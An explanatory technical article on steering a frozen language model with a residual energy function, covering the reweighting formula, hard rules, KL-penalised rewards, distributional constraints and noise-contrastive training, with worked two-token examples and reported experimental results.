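# Steering a frozen language model with a residual energy function

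## What it means to multiply an energy onto a frozen language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. A residual energy function is a second, learned program that gives each text a single number, which raises or lowers the probability the language model assigned. The language model itself does not change. Developers use this method to correct the outputs of a fluent model that they cannot or would rather not retrain.

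### The base model and what "frozen" means

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability so that the probabilities sum to one. A program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

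The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a distribution over whole responses. For a response x made of tokens x₁ to x_T,

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The chain rule involves no approximation, as Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, points out: the product equals the probability of the whole text exactly. One model therefore has two equally valid descriptions, as a next-token predictor and as a distribution over finished responses. Every probability also depends on the prompt, which the formulas leave out for brevity.

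A neural language model computes its probabilities from parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a frozen model, these parameters stay fixed. The frozen model whose probabilities the energy function corrects is called the base model. Adding the energy function doesn't change the base model's own next-token distribution for a given prompt and preceding tokens, because all the steering happens outside the network.

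### Energy, weight and target distribution

An energy is a positive or negative number E(x) assigned to a text x, with lower numbers for more favoured texts. The base model's probability of x is multiplied by the weight exp(−E(x)). An energy of 0 gives a weight of 1, an energy of 2.3 gives a weight of about 0.1, and an energy of −0.7 gives a weight of about 2. (This weight is unrelated to a network's parameters, which are also called weights.) Because the weight is an exponential, it is always above zero, and adding two energies multiplies their weights.

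After the multiplication, the scores P(x)exp(−E(x)) no longer sum to one. Dividing each by their total restores a proper distribution:

P*(x) = P(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(y) exp(−E(y)), summed over all possible texts y

P*, the target distribution, is the exact reweighted distribution. Z is the normalising constant, also called the partition function. Because the base probabilities sum to one, Z is also the average weight of the texts that the base model produces.

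Energy-based models differ from ordinary language models in needing Z. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) classes energy-based models as un-normalised and ordinary language models as self-normalised. An ordinary model's probabilities sum to one at every step by construction, whereas an energy gives only relative scores until someone computes or estimates Z. So the absolute level of an energy has no meaning. Adding 5 to the energy of every text shrinks every weight, and therefore Z, by the same factor, so P* does not change.

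### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only A and B, and every response is two tokens long. The base model starts with A or B with equal probability. After an A, it gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and after a B, it gives each 0.5. By the chain rule, AA has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probabilities of the other three responses are calculated the same way. Now suppose a developer wants fewer responses that end in A, and gives those responses an energy of 2.30 and all others 0.

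| Response | Base probability | Energy | Weight | Base × weight | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.122 |
| AB | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| BA | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.676 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 0.37 | 1.00 (rounded) |

Responses ending in A fall from 70 per cent of the total to about 19 per cent. With a weight of 0.1, AA falls from 0.45 to 0.122, a little over a quarter of its old probability rather than a tenth, because dividing by Z scales everything back up. The weights exactly determine how the ratio between two responses changes. The base model made AA nine times as probable as AB, and the tenfold penalty reduces that ratio to 0.9, so the disfavoured AA is still nearly as common as the permitted AB.

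Reweighting does not change the relative probabilities of responses with equal energy. BB was five times as probable as AB before the reweighting, and it still is afterward. The developer asked only for fewer responses ending in A, and most of the probability went to BB because the base model already gave BB more probability than AB.

*Refining Generative Language Models using Discriminative Learning* (Sandbank, 2008) describes a sampling procedure that works when no weight exceeds 1. A program draws a text from the base model and keeps it with a probability equal to its weight. Otherwise it discards the text and draws another. The texts it keeps follow the target distribution exactly, and Z is the fraction of drafts it keeps. In the example, 70 per cent of the drafts end in A and the program discards nine in ten of those, which is 63 per cent of all drafts, so Z is 0.37.

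### Why the energy is "residual"

In statistics a residual is what remains after a model has explained as much as it can. Taking logarithms of the formula for P* shows the same relation here:

log P*(x) = log P(x) − E(x) − log Z

Apart from the constant log Z, the energy of a text is its log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the target. If the base model already matched the target, the right energy would be the same for every text and would have no effect.

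The two-token example shows how the base model simplifies the energy function. Without a base model, the energy function would need four different values to produce the target distribution: 2.11 for AA, 2.00 for AB, 2.69 for BA and 0.39 for BB. The residual energy needs only two, and a single rule about the last token gives both. The difference is much larger for real text, because an energy function without a base model would have to encode spelling, grammar and general knowledge as well as preferences between good sentences.

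Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues introduced the name "residual energy function" for E in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), because the language model stays fixed throughout training. They were formalising an observation by Bakhtin and others, who in 2019 trained classifiers to tell human text from machine text and argued that such a classifier operates in the "residual" space of the language model.

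### Products and mixtures

Two models can be combined by averaging their probabilities or by multiplying them. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) contrasts these methods. A mixture takes a weighted average of several distributions, which amounts to picking one of the models at random and letting it generate the output alone. A product of experts multiplies the models' scores for each output and rescales the results to sum to one. Hinton adds in a footnote that an expert's score need not be a probability, as long as it is positive. The weight exp(−E(x)) is positive, so multiplying a base model's probabilities by it and rescaling gives a product of two experts.

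In a product, a factor near zero makes an output very unlikely however high the other factor is, whereas in a mixture each model keeps its own share of the output. Suppose the developer in the example tightens the penalty and gives responses ending in A a weight of 0.001. Under the product, their total probability drops to about 0.2 per cent. For a mixture, the developer would first have to rescale the four weights into a probability distribution and then average it with the base model. With equal shares, responses ending in A would still make up 35 per cent of the output, half of their original 70 per cent. No harsher penalty could push them below that, since half of all outputs would come from the base model.

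The veto also means that each expert needs to enforce only some of the constraints. Hinton's example for sentences has one expert that makes tenses agree, a second that makes subject and verb agree in number, and a third that makes colour adjectives more likely to follow size adjectives than to precede them. Each can assign much of its probability to nonsense, as long as different experts assign it to different nonsense. An energy function for politeness can therefore give the same low energy to a courteous reply and to a jumble of courteous words, because the base model gives the jumble so little probability that the mistake seldom matters. The base model also vetoes any text to which it gives near-zero probability, and an energy of ordinary size will not override that veto.

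Hinton states at the outset that it is hard to generate samples from a product of models. A program can sample from a mixture by picking one model and running it, but no comparably simple method exists for a product, because neither model alone produces outputs in the right proportions.

### Energies on next tokens and energies on whole responses

The formula for P* does not specify what x stands for, and that choice determines how much computation Z requires and what kind of property an energy can express.

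At the smaller scale, the energy scores one candidate next token given the text so far. The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by that token's weight, divides by the sum of these products, Z, and draws a token. Z is a sum over the vocabulary and changes at every step. Deng and colleagues built a model of this type as a baseline by adding the log-probabilities of a second next-token model to those of the frozen one. Each Z was a sum over their vocabulary of 50,096 entries, which is trivial to compute.

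An energy on whole responses scores a finished text, so Z becomes a sum over every text the model could have written. For the 40-token continuations that Deng and colleagues generated, the sum has 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸. No computer can enumerate that many, so any method that needs Z has to estimate it.

Rosenfeld nevertheless counted normalisation as an advantage of the whole-sentence approach. A whole-sentence energy has a single normalising constant, Z, common to all sentences, whereas the constant for next-word energies depends on the preceding words, so a program must recompute it at every position of every sentence. Normalisation can be an advantage or a difficulty, depending on the use. A speech recogniser choosing between two candidate transcriptions needs only the ratio of their probabilities, and Z cancels out of that ratio. When the model continues a prompt, Z depends on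 the prompt but is the same for every response to it, so ranking the responses doesn't require Z either, though reporting an actual probability does.

An energy that scores a whole response can capture properties that belong to no single token. Rosenfeld lists agreement in person and number, semantic coherence, whether a sentence parses at all, and even length, and calls some such phenomena impossible or at best awkward to encode one word at a time. Sandbank ran a small test on a collection of spoken questions about air travel with a vocabulary of 603 words. The base model was a trigram, which predicts each word from the two before it and so tends to drift off topic in mid-sentence. For example, it produced "what type of airplane is have an early morning". Sandbank trained classifiers to recognise the model's own sentences and lowered the probability of sentences they flagged. A proficient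 but non-native English speaker then judged 200 sentences from each model and found 66 per cent grammatical after the correction, against 43 per cent before. A modern model conditions on all the preceding text and makes few errors of this kind, so the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the gain today. The reason to expect a gain still holds, because a next-token score is fixed before the rest of the response exists.

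In the two-token example, the probability of the first token depends on whether the energy applies to whole responses or to individual tokens. An opening A usually leads to AA, which carries the penalty, so an energy on whole responses lowers the probability of opening with A from 0.5 in the base model to 0.122 + 0.135, or about 0.257, in the target distribution. If the developer instead applies the same tenfold penalty as a token-level energy on the second token only, A keeps its base probability of 0.5 as the first token. The second token is then normalised separately after each opening, by 0.19 after A and 0.55 after B. Because these constants differ, they do not cancel, and the resulting distribution over whole responses is not P*.

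### Origins

The formula is older than neural language models. Sandbank traces it to work by Rosenfeld in 1997, which multiplies a baseline model's probability for a sentence by the exponential of a weighted sum of features and divides by Z. The features can be any computable properties of the sentence, and their weighted sum is the negative of an energy. *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models* (Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld, 1999) looked for useful features by comparing real sentences with sentences from a trigram model. It found 6,798 in a corpus of telephone conversations, but the gains in prediction and speech recognition were small. *Whole-sentence exponential language models* (Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu, 2001) is the journal paper on the approach. Hinton came to products of experts through different work, mainly on handwritten digits and other images, and trained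 all the experts together, with none frozen. Later work used neural networks for both the baseline model and the energy function. According to Deng and colleagues, Wang and Ou used the same residual form for speech recognition in 2018, with a recurrent network as the generator and a part-convolutional, part-recurrent network as the energy function, and Parshakova and colleagues used the form in 2019. Deng and colleagues applied it to large transformer models, the architecture behind current language models, and used it to generate text as well as to rescore candidates.

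## Choosing the energy: rules, rewards and proportions

The formula P*(x) = P(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z works with any energy, so a developer must decide what energy to give each text. The right form depends on the goal, which may be to forbid some texts, make a kind of text rarer, favour texts that score well, or change how often something appears across many responses.

### Hard rules

Every finite energy gives a weight above zero, so forbidding a text outright takes an infinite energy, which gives a weight of exactly 0. Permitted texts get an energy of 0 and a weight of 1. Z is then the total base probability of the permitted texts, and the formula becomes

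P*(x) = P(x) / P(permitted) if x is permitted, and 0 otherwise

The target distribution is, by the definition of conditional probability, the base model conditioned on the rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave normally. The base probabilities of all texts without curses are multiplied by the same factor, 1/Z, so the rule does not make the remaining text less fluent.

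In the two-token example, banning responses that end in A leaves only AB and BB, which have base probabilities of 0.05 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 0.3, gives target probabilities of 0.167 and 0.833. If the base model gave both responses probability 0, Z would be 0 and no target distribution would exist.

### A fixed penalty on a class of texts

A softer option is to give every text in some class C the same finite energy λ and every other text an energy of 0. This has a simple effect on the odds of the class, which are its probability divided by the probability of all other texts.

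Let p be the base probability of C. The energy multiplies the probability of each text in C by exp(−λ)/Z and the probability of each text outside it by 1/Z. Adding up the texts on each side gives

P*(C) = p · exp(−λ) / Z and P*(not C) = (1 − p) / Z

Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

P*(C) / P*(not C) = exp(−λ) · p / (1 − p)

So the penalty multiplies the odds of the class C by exp(−λ) for any base model. The probability ratio between two texts stays the same if both are in C or both are outside it, because their energies are equal.

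In the example, the base odds of ending in A are 0.7 to 0.3, or 7:3. A penalty of 2.30 multiplies them by 0.1, which gives 7:30. That is a probability of 7/37, the same 19 per cent found earlier by adding up the table. The odds between the two penalised responses, AA and BA, stay at 9:5.

A developer can also use the rule in reverse, setting λ to log(base odds / desired odds) to reach a desired share. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works through the equivalent case of a bonus for valid outputs, which gives the same target as an equal penalty on invalid ones because only differences in energy matter. For 90 per cent of outputs to be valid, the bonus must be 4.4 if the base model's outputs are valid 10 per cent of the time, 2.2 if they are valid half the time, and 0 if they are already valid 90 per cent of the time. A developer can therefore predict little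 from the size of a penalty without knowing the base rate. Dymetman recommends choosing the desired share first and estimating the base rate from a batch of the base model's outputs. Base rates also differ between prompts, so one fixed penalty produces different shares on different prompts.

An energy can take different values for texts in the same class, which changes the ratios of their probabilities. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) describes soft constraints that lower a text's log-probability according to how badly the text violates them. If such an energy's values stay within a fixed range, it can change the odds of any class only by a limited factor.

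### Rewards

The developer often has a reward r(x), a score that is higher for better texts. It may come from a model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The natural choice of energy is the negative of the reward, but the developer must still decide how much weight to give the reward relative to the base probabilities.

Maximising the average reward alone gives a poor answer, because the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it occurs even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The standard measure of that movement is the KL divergence

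KL(q‖P) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / P(x) )

which is zero when the distributions q and P are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The developer then looks for the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = (average reward under q) − β · KL(q‖P)

where β is a positive number that sets how much reward must be gained to justify each nat of divergence.

To find the best q, define P*(x) = P(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z and write out how far an arbitrary q lies from it:

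KL(q‖P*) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) · Z / (P(x) exp(r(x)/β)) )
= KL(q‖P) − (average reward under q)/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖P*)

Because β log Z does not depend on q and KL(q‖P*) is never negative, J is largest only when q equals P*, the base model reweighted with energy −r(x)/β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of J with respect to each probability to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

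Suppose a response in the two-token example earns a reward of 1 if it ends in B and 0 if it ends in A. The odds rule then gives the effect of each β.

| β | Energy gap, 1/β | Share ending in B | KL from the base, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 32% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.434 | 2.30 | 81% | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 98% | 1.11 |
| approaching 0 | unlimited | approaching 100% | approaching 1.20 |

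A large β leaves the base model nearly unchanged. With a yes-or-no reward, as β approaches 0, the target approaches the base model conditioned on success, which is the same target the hard rule gives. Dymetman shows that of all distributions that always succeed, this one is closest to the base model, at a divergence of −log P(success), which here is −log 0.3, or 1.20 nats. Without the KL term, a distribution that always produced AB would score as well as one that kept AB and BB at 1:5.

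With a graded reward, a small β magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose AB has a reward of 1.1 and BB has a reward of 1.0. The difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of AB against BB by exp(0.1/β), which is 1.1 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, AB has 97 per cent of the probability, although the base model made BB five times as likely. If the extra 0.1 was an error in the reward, that error determines almost every output.

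### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the target distribution is the posterior. The match is exact when β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | inoffensive) = P(x) · P(inoffensive | x) / P(inoffensive)

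Here Z is P(inoffensive), the share of the base model's outputs that are inoffensive. Sandbank's procedure keeps each draft with a probability equal to its weight. This is the same kind of update, where the evidence is that the draft was kept. Halving β squares the weight, as if each draft had to pass twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the KL penalty as setting the strength of the update. A strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one is equivalent to updating on nearly certain evidence.

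This interpretation fits less well when the reward is learned from human preferences, because exp(r(x)) is then not the probability of an observable event. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings. It also does not explain why average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training in experiments by Bai and others.

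For a frozen model, the more useful part of their argument is that a developer first chooses a target distribution, P*, and then separately chooses how to approximate it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on a preference reward with a KL penalty, changes the model's parameters to bring it closer to P*. Decoding-time methods, such as discarding unacceptable drafts, leave the parameters unchanged and try to sample from P* directly. Either approach can fail because the target was wrong or because the approximation was poor.

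Dymetman gives a small example of poor approximation. The texts were three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and had to begin and end with the same token. The base model obeyed this rule about 35 per cent of the time. Dymetman then trained a simpler model on the KL-penalised reward. Its last token could depend only on the middle one, so it could not represent the target distribution. At 1/β = 5 it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at 1/β = 10 it put 97 per cent on just one of them. The base model conditioned on the rule would have given about 49 per cent to the six other valid sequences. The formula for the target was correct, and the collapse happened because the trained model could not match it. Sampling exactly from the reweighted base model would avoid this collapse.

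### Proportions across many responses

Some goals apply to a collection of texts rather than to each text. For example, a developer may want half of a model's biographies to be about women. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) handles such goals with features, which are measurable properties of a text. A feature φ(x) might be 1 if the text x is about a woman and 0 if not. The developer specifies the average value of each feature, and the target is the distribution with those averages that is closest to the base model in KL divergence.

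The answer is again a reweighted base model:

P*(x) = P(x) exp( −λ₁φ₁(x) − … − λₖφₖ(x) ) / Z

The numbers λ₁ to λₖ are multipliers, chosen so that the averages come out as required. A positive multiplier makes its feature rarer and a negative one makes it more common. (Khalifa and colleagues write the multipliers with the opposite sign.)

To see why no other distribution is closer, take any distribution c with the required averages and split its divergence from the base:

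KL(c‖P) = KL(c‖P*) + Σ c(x) log( P*(x) / P(x) )

By the formula for P*, the logarithm in the last term is a weighted sum of the features minus log Z. Its average under c depends only on the feature averages, which are the same for every permitted c. P* itself is one permitted choice, so the last term must equal KL(P*‖P), and

KL(c‖P) = KL(c‖P*) + KL(P*‖P)

Every other candidate is therefore farther from the base than P* is, by exactly KL(c‖P*).

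If a developer wants half of the two-token responses to end in A, the odds of that ending must fall from 7:3 to 1:1, so the multiplier is log(7/3), or 0.85. The resulting probabilities are 0.321 for AA, 0.083 for AB, 0.179 for BA and 0.417 for BB, and this distribution is 0.09 nats from the base. A model that wrote only AA and AB, equally often, would also meet the target but would be 1.20 nats from the base.

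### Fitting the multipliers

With one yes-or-no feature, the odds rule gives the multiplier directly. With several features, changing one multiplier usually changes the averages of the other features. In the example, the multiplier of 0.85 also lowers the share of responses starting with A from 50 to 40 per cent. To keep that share at 50 per cent as well, the developer needs multipliers of 1.10 on ending in A and −0.51 on starting with A. The probabilities are then 0.375 for AA and BB and 0.125 for AB and BA.

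For real text, Khalifa and colleagues fit the multipliers from a sample. They draw 20,000 texts from the base model and compute each text's features once. For each trial set of multipliers, they weight each text by its exponential factor and take the weighted average of each feature, which estimates its average under the target distribution. They then adjust the multipliers, but not the base model, by gradient descent until the squared distance between the estimated and desired averages falls below 0.01. This tolerance is loose enough that, with a single feature, a fit meant to reach 50 per cent may stop at 40.

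In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) show that finite multipliers exist if the desired averages lie strictly inside the range that distributions over the base model's texts can reach. No multipliers could produce 60 per cent women, 60 per cent scientists and no women scientists. When a solution exists, they find it by maximising a function with a single peak, so a standard solver cannot get stuck on a worse answer. With a finite sample, the desired averages must also be achievable by reweighting the sampled texts. In a simulation with 100,000 samples, the fit usually had no solution when there were more than 30 features.

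Developers can also add requirements later. Khalifa and colleagues show that adding a feature to an already fitted target leads to the same distribution as fitting all the features together from the base. They also write that the old multipliers can be reused directly, but this is true only if they are used as starting values. In the example above, adding the second requirement moved the first multiplier from 0.85 to 1.10.

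### What Khalifa and colleagues measured

A fitted energy defines a target but does not produce text. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a new model to imitate the target, starting from a copy of the base model. This new model generates the text instead of the frozen base, so their results depend on both the quality of the target and how well the new model imitates it.

They first tested 17 hard rules, each meant to hold for 100 per cent of outputs, on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Nine rules each required a particular word. The original model used these words at rates from about 7 texts in 1,000 for "US" to 6 in 100,000 for "amusing". Four more rules required a word from a topic list, and four required a classifier's approval. The average share of outputs that satisfied the rule was still rising when training stopped but had not reached 100 per cent.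 A comparison method that trained on the reward with a KL penalty satisfied the rules slightly more often, but its outputs were less varied. Under the rule that text be "very positive", one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism made up 4,418 of the comparison method's 10,000 samples.

A separate test shows how much of the shortfall can come from imitation. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". These were exact samples from the target distribution. But after the researchers trained GPT-2 on them, the version that best predicted held-out examples used the word in only 56 per cent of its outputs. Filtering the frozen model's outputs guaranteed the word but took about 217 drafts per text, while the trained model needed little compute to run.

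The tests of proportions used a GPT-2 model already trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They used pronoun counts to determine whether a biography was about a woman, and word lists to identify professions.

| Test | Feature | Base model | Desired | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proportion | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four proportions | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
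| | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Rule and proportion | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| Rule and proportion | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

The new models moved in the right direction each time but fell well short of their targets where the base rate was low. For women alone, the odds had to rise 12.5-fold, which takes a multiplier of −2.5, and the new model raised them about sevenfold. Part of the gap may come from the loose fitting tolerance and the rest from imperfect imitation. Exact sampling from a well-fitted target would therefore do better than these figures. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) tests sampling methods on the same kind of targets.

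The problem persists in larger models. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has nine billion parameters, made the lawyer a woman in only 18 per cent of children's stories that began by introducing a lawyer. Asking for equal numbers in the prompt helped but left a substantial imbalance. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, to balance several professions at once. This reduced the imbalance, but of six professions left out of the training, four improved and two became more unbalanced. The odds rule suggests why correcting some professions can unbalance others. Raising 18 per cent to 50 multiplies the odds by about 4.6, and the same factor would make an already balanced profession 82 per cent women.

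### Adding energies together

Because weights multiply, energies add, so a developer who wants text that is both polite and short can use E(x) = a₁E₁(x) + a₂E₂(x), where the coefficients a₁ and a₂ set how much each goal counts. The result is a product of experts with one more factor. If the developer can state what share of texts should have each property, fitting determines the coefficients. Otherwise someone has to choose them by trial and error.

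Adding energies counts shared evidence twice. If two classifiers detect the same flaw and each gives the text a weight of 0.1, the weights multiply to 0.01, even though the second classifier provided no new information.

Goals can also conflict with each other or with the base model. Suppose the developer gives an energy of 2.30 to responses ending in A and another 2.30 to responses starting with B. Only AB avoids both penalties, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.05. In the target, AB rises to 41 per cent, but AA and BB, which each incur one penalty, still make up 57 per cent. Finite energies always produce a compromise like this, whereas hard rules that contradict each other leave no permitted text and a Z of 0.

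In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) measured these compromises using a sum of energies from ready-made models. BERT, a model that predicts hidden words, provided the fluency energy and so filled the role that the base model plays in a residual energy. One task was to reverse the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews while changing few words. When the sentiment classifier had more weight, a separate classifier labelled 90 per cent of the rewrites successful, and the average rewrite changed 2.84 words. When keeping the original words had more weight, success fell to 83 per cent and the average change to 1.83 words.

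Another task was to rewrite sentences so that the characters acted more decisively, for instance by replacing "wish" with "pursue". Success was measured with both a classifier and a list of decisive verbs, which often gave different results. With the classifier's energy alone, the rewrites passed the classifier's test 97 per cent of the time and the verb list's test 69 per cent. With the verb list's energy alone, these figures were 23 and 86 per cent. Adding the two energies gave 90 and 89 per cent, but the rewrites changed more words than with either energy alone. They were also less predictable under GPT-2, a sign of less fluent text.

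## Learning the energy from text the frozen model produces

A developer can write down an energy for a banned word or a fixed proportion, but not for a goal such as sounding like a well-edited news report. For such goals, the developer usually has examples and can learn the energy from them. The standard method, noise-contrastive estimation, trains a classifier to distinguish the examples from text the base model generated, and takes the energy from the classifier's output.

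### How a classifier becomes an energy

A program splits each example into a prompt and its real continuation, and the base model writes its own continuation of the same prompt. The classifier is a neural network that reads a prompt and a continuation together and outputs a single number, E(x). It gives the continuation a probability of 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) of being real, so a low number means that the text is probably real. Training adjusts the classifier, and never the base model, to maximise

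(average of log 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) over real continuations) + (average of log 1/(1 + exp(−E(x))) over the base model's continuations)

This sum rises when real continuations get lower energies and the base model's continuations get higher ones.

Let D(x) be the probability of a continuation x in real text. If the training set holds equal numbers of real and machine-written continuations, a share D(x) / (D(x) + P(x)) of the copies of x are real, and the best possible classifier outputs exactly that share. The odds that x is real are then D(x)/P(x). The logarithm of these odds is the classifier's logit, which equals −E(x) under the formula above. Therefore

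E(x) = log P(x) − log D(x)

This is the residual energy for a target distribution that matches real text. Its normalizing constant Z is 1, because P(x)exp(−E(x)) equals D(x), and the probabilities D(x) sum to one.

In the two-token example, suppose that people's responses follow the target distribution that the developer's tenfold penalty produced. A classifier that sees 1,000 responses from people and 1,000 from the base model would find roughly these counts:

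| Response | From people | From the base model | Share from people | Learned energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 122 | 450 | 21% | 1.31 |
| AB | 135 | 50 | 73% | −0.99 |
| BA | 68 | 250 | 21% | 1.31 |
| BB | 676 | 250 | 73% | −0.99 |

The gap between the two energies is 2.30, the same penalty the developer set by hand. Both energies are 0.99 lower than the hand-set ones, which changes Z from 0.37 to 1. The correct weight is the classifier's odds. Using its probabilities, 0.73 and 0.21, as weights would give a penalty of only 3.4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

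Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, describe the general method, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. In the general form, a developer wants to fit a model and picks a separate "noise" distribution to supply the contrasting examples. The logit is the model's log-probability minus the noise distribution's, so a program has to compute both. A residual energy function makes this simpler because the base model is the noise distribution and is also a factor of the model being fitted. The logit becomes

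(log P(x) − E(x)) − log P(x) = −E(x)

The base probability cancels, so training needs the base model's texts but not its probabilities.

Training need not use equal numbers of real and machine-written texts. With 16 machine-written texts for every real one, the odds that a text is real fall by a factor of 16. Unless the training formula corrects for this, every energy rises by log 16, or 2.77, and Z becomes 1/16, but the target distribution stays the same.

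Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a language model, would instead adjust the energy to make the real texts as probable as possible under the reweighted distribution. Each training step would then need new samples from that distribution. Deng and colleagues considered Gibbs sampling, which redraws one token at a time. Doing this exactly would take about 50,000 passes through the network per token, one for each word in the vocabulary. The base model's continuations don't change during training, so they can be generated once and stored.

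### When the answer is exact

The classifier yields the exact energy if the base model can produce every text that occurs in the real data, the classifier can represent the correct energy, and the training data is unlimited. Real projects don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Neural language models normally give every token some probability, so in principle they can produce any text. But if the base model almost never produces anything like the real text, the classification task is easy, and many different energies solve it about equally well. A classifier that gives a real text a 99 per cent probability of being real and one that gives it 99.9 per cent are both nearly always right, but their weights for the text, 99 and 999, differ about tenfold. Gutmann and colleagues describe a remedy by Rhodes and others, who insert intermediate distributions between the model's text and real text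 and train a classifier for each small step. The classifiers' logits add up to the full log-ratio. Another option is to repeat the procedure with new machine-written examples, but these must be sampled from the reweighted model.

The condition on the classifier is demanding because Z must equal 1 for each prompt. Ma and Collins (2018) point out in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that the number of these constraints grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, while the classifier has a fixed number of parameters.

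Suppose a tenfold penalty on endings in A is correct for two prompts, but the base model ends with A 70 per cent of the time after the first and 10 per cent after the second. With an energy of 2.30 for A and 0 for other endings, Z is 0.37 for the first prompt and 0.91 for the second. Bringing both to 1 requires shifting the energies by a different amount for each prompt, which a classifier that reads only the last token cannot do. If it trains on equal amounts of data from both prompts, it learns energies 1.79 apart, a sixfold penalty. After the first prompt, the reweighted model then ends 28 per cent of its responses in A instead of the correct 19 per cent.

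A ranking version of the method avoids this error. It presents one real continuation x₀ together with several base continuations x₁ to x_K of the same prompt, and maximises the average of

log( exp(−E(x₀)) / (exp(−E(x₀)) + exp(−E(x₁)) + … + exp(−E(x_K))) )

Adding a constant to every energy for one prompt leaves this fraction unchanged, so the classifier does not have to make Z equal 1. Ma and Collins proved that, with enough data, the ranking version finds the correct distribution even when Z varies between prompts, and that the yes-or-no version sometimes does not. In the example, the ranking version would recover the full penalty of 2.30. However, it determines the energy only up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

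The derivation also assumes that the machine-written examples are random samples from the base model, but developers don't always produce them that way. *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a system that used beam search, which looks for the most probable transcriptions. The resulting classifier separates correct transcriptions from likely mistakes, which is useful for choosing among candidates, but its logit no longer estimates the ratio between the real-text and base distributions.

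### The experiment by Deng and colleagues

Deng and colleagues tested the yes-or-no version on CC-News, a news collection of about 16 billion words, and on about half a billion words of fiction. Each prompt had 120 tokens and each continuation had 40. The base models had 203 million parameters in either 12 or 24 layers. To save time, the researchers generated the base continuations in advance, 16 for each news prompt and 128 for each fiction prompt.

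The paper compares two designs for the energy network. In the causal design, the network's representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, as in the base model. In the bidirectional design, the representation also depends on later tokens, which a next-token predictor cannot use.

The main measure was perplexity on real text that the models had not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The table gives the results on news.

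| Model | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.57 | 14.89 |
| Base model and a second next-token model, multiplied | 16.17 | 14.89 |
| Larger ordinary model, 408 million parameters | 15.74 | 13.92 |
| Base model with causal energy, 203 million | 15.57–15.58 | 13.81–13.82 |
| Base model with bidirectional energy, 125 million | 14.61–14.64 | 13.01–13.03 |
| Base model with bidirectional energy, 203 million | not reported | 12.38–12.42 |
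| Base model with RoBERTa-Large energy, 355 million | 13.97–14.00 | 12.10–12.16 |

The drop from 14.89 to about 12.1 compounds over 40 tokens, so the reweighted model gives a typical real continuation more than 3,000 times the probability that the base model gives it.

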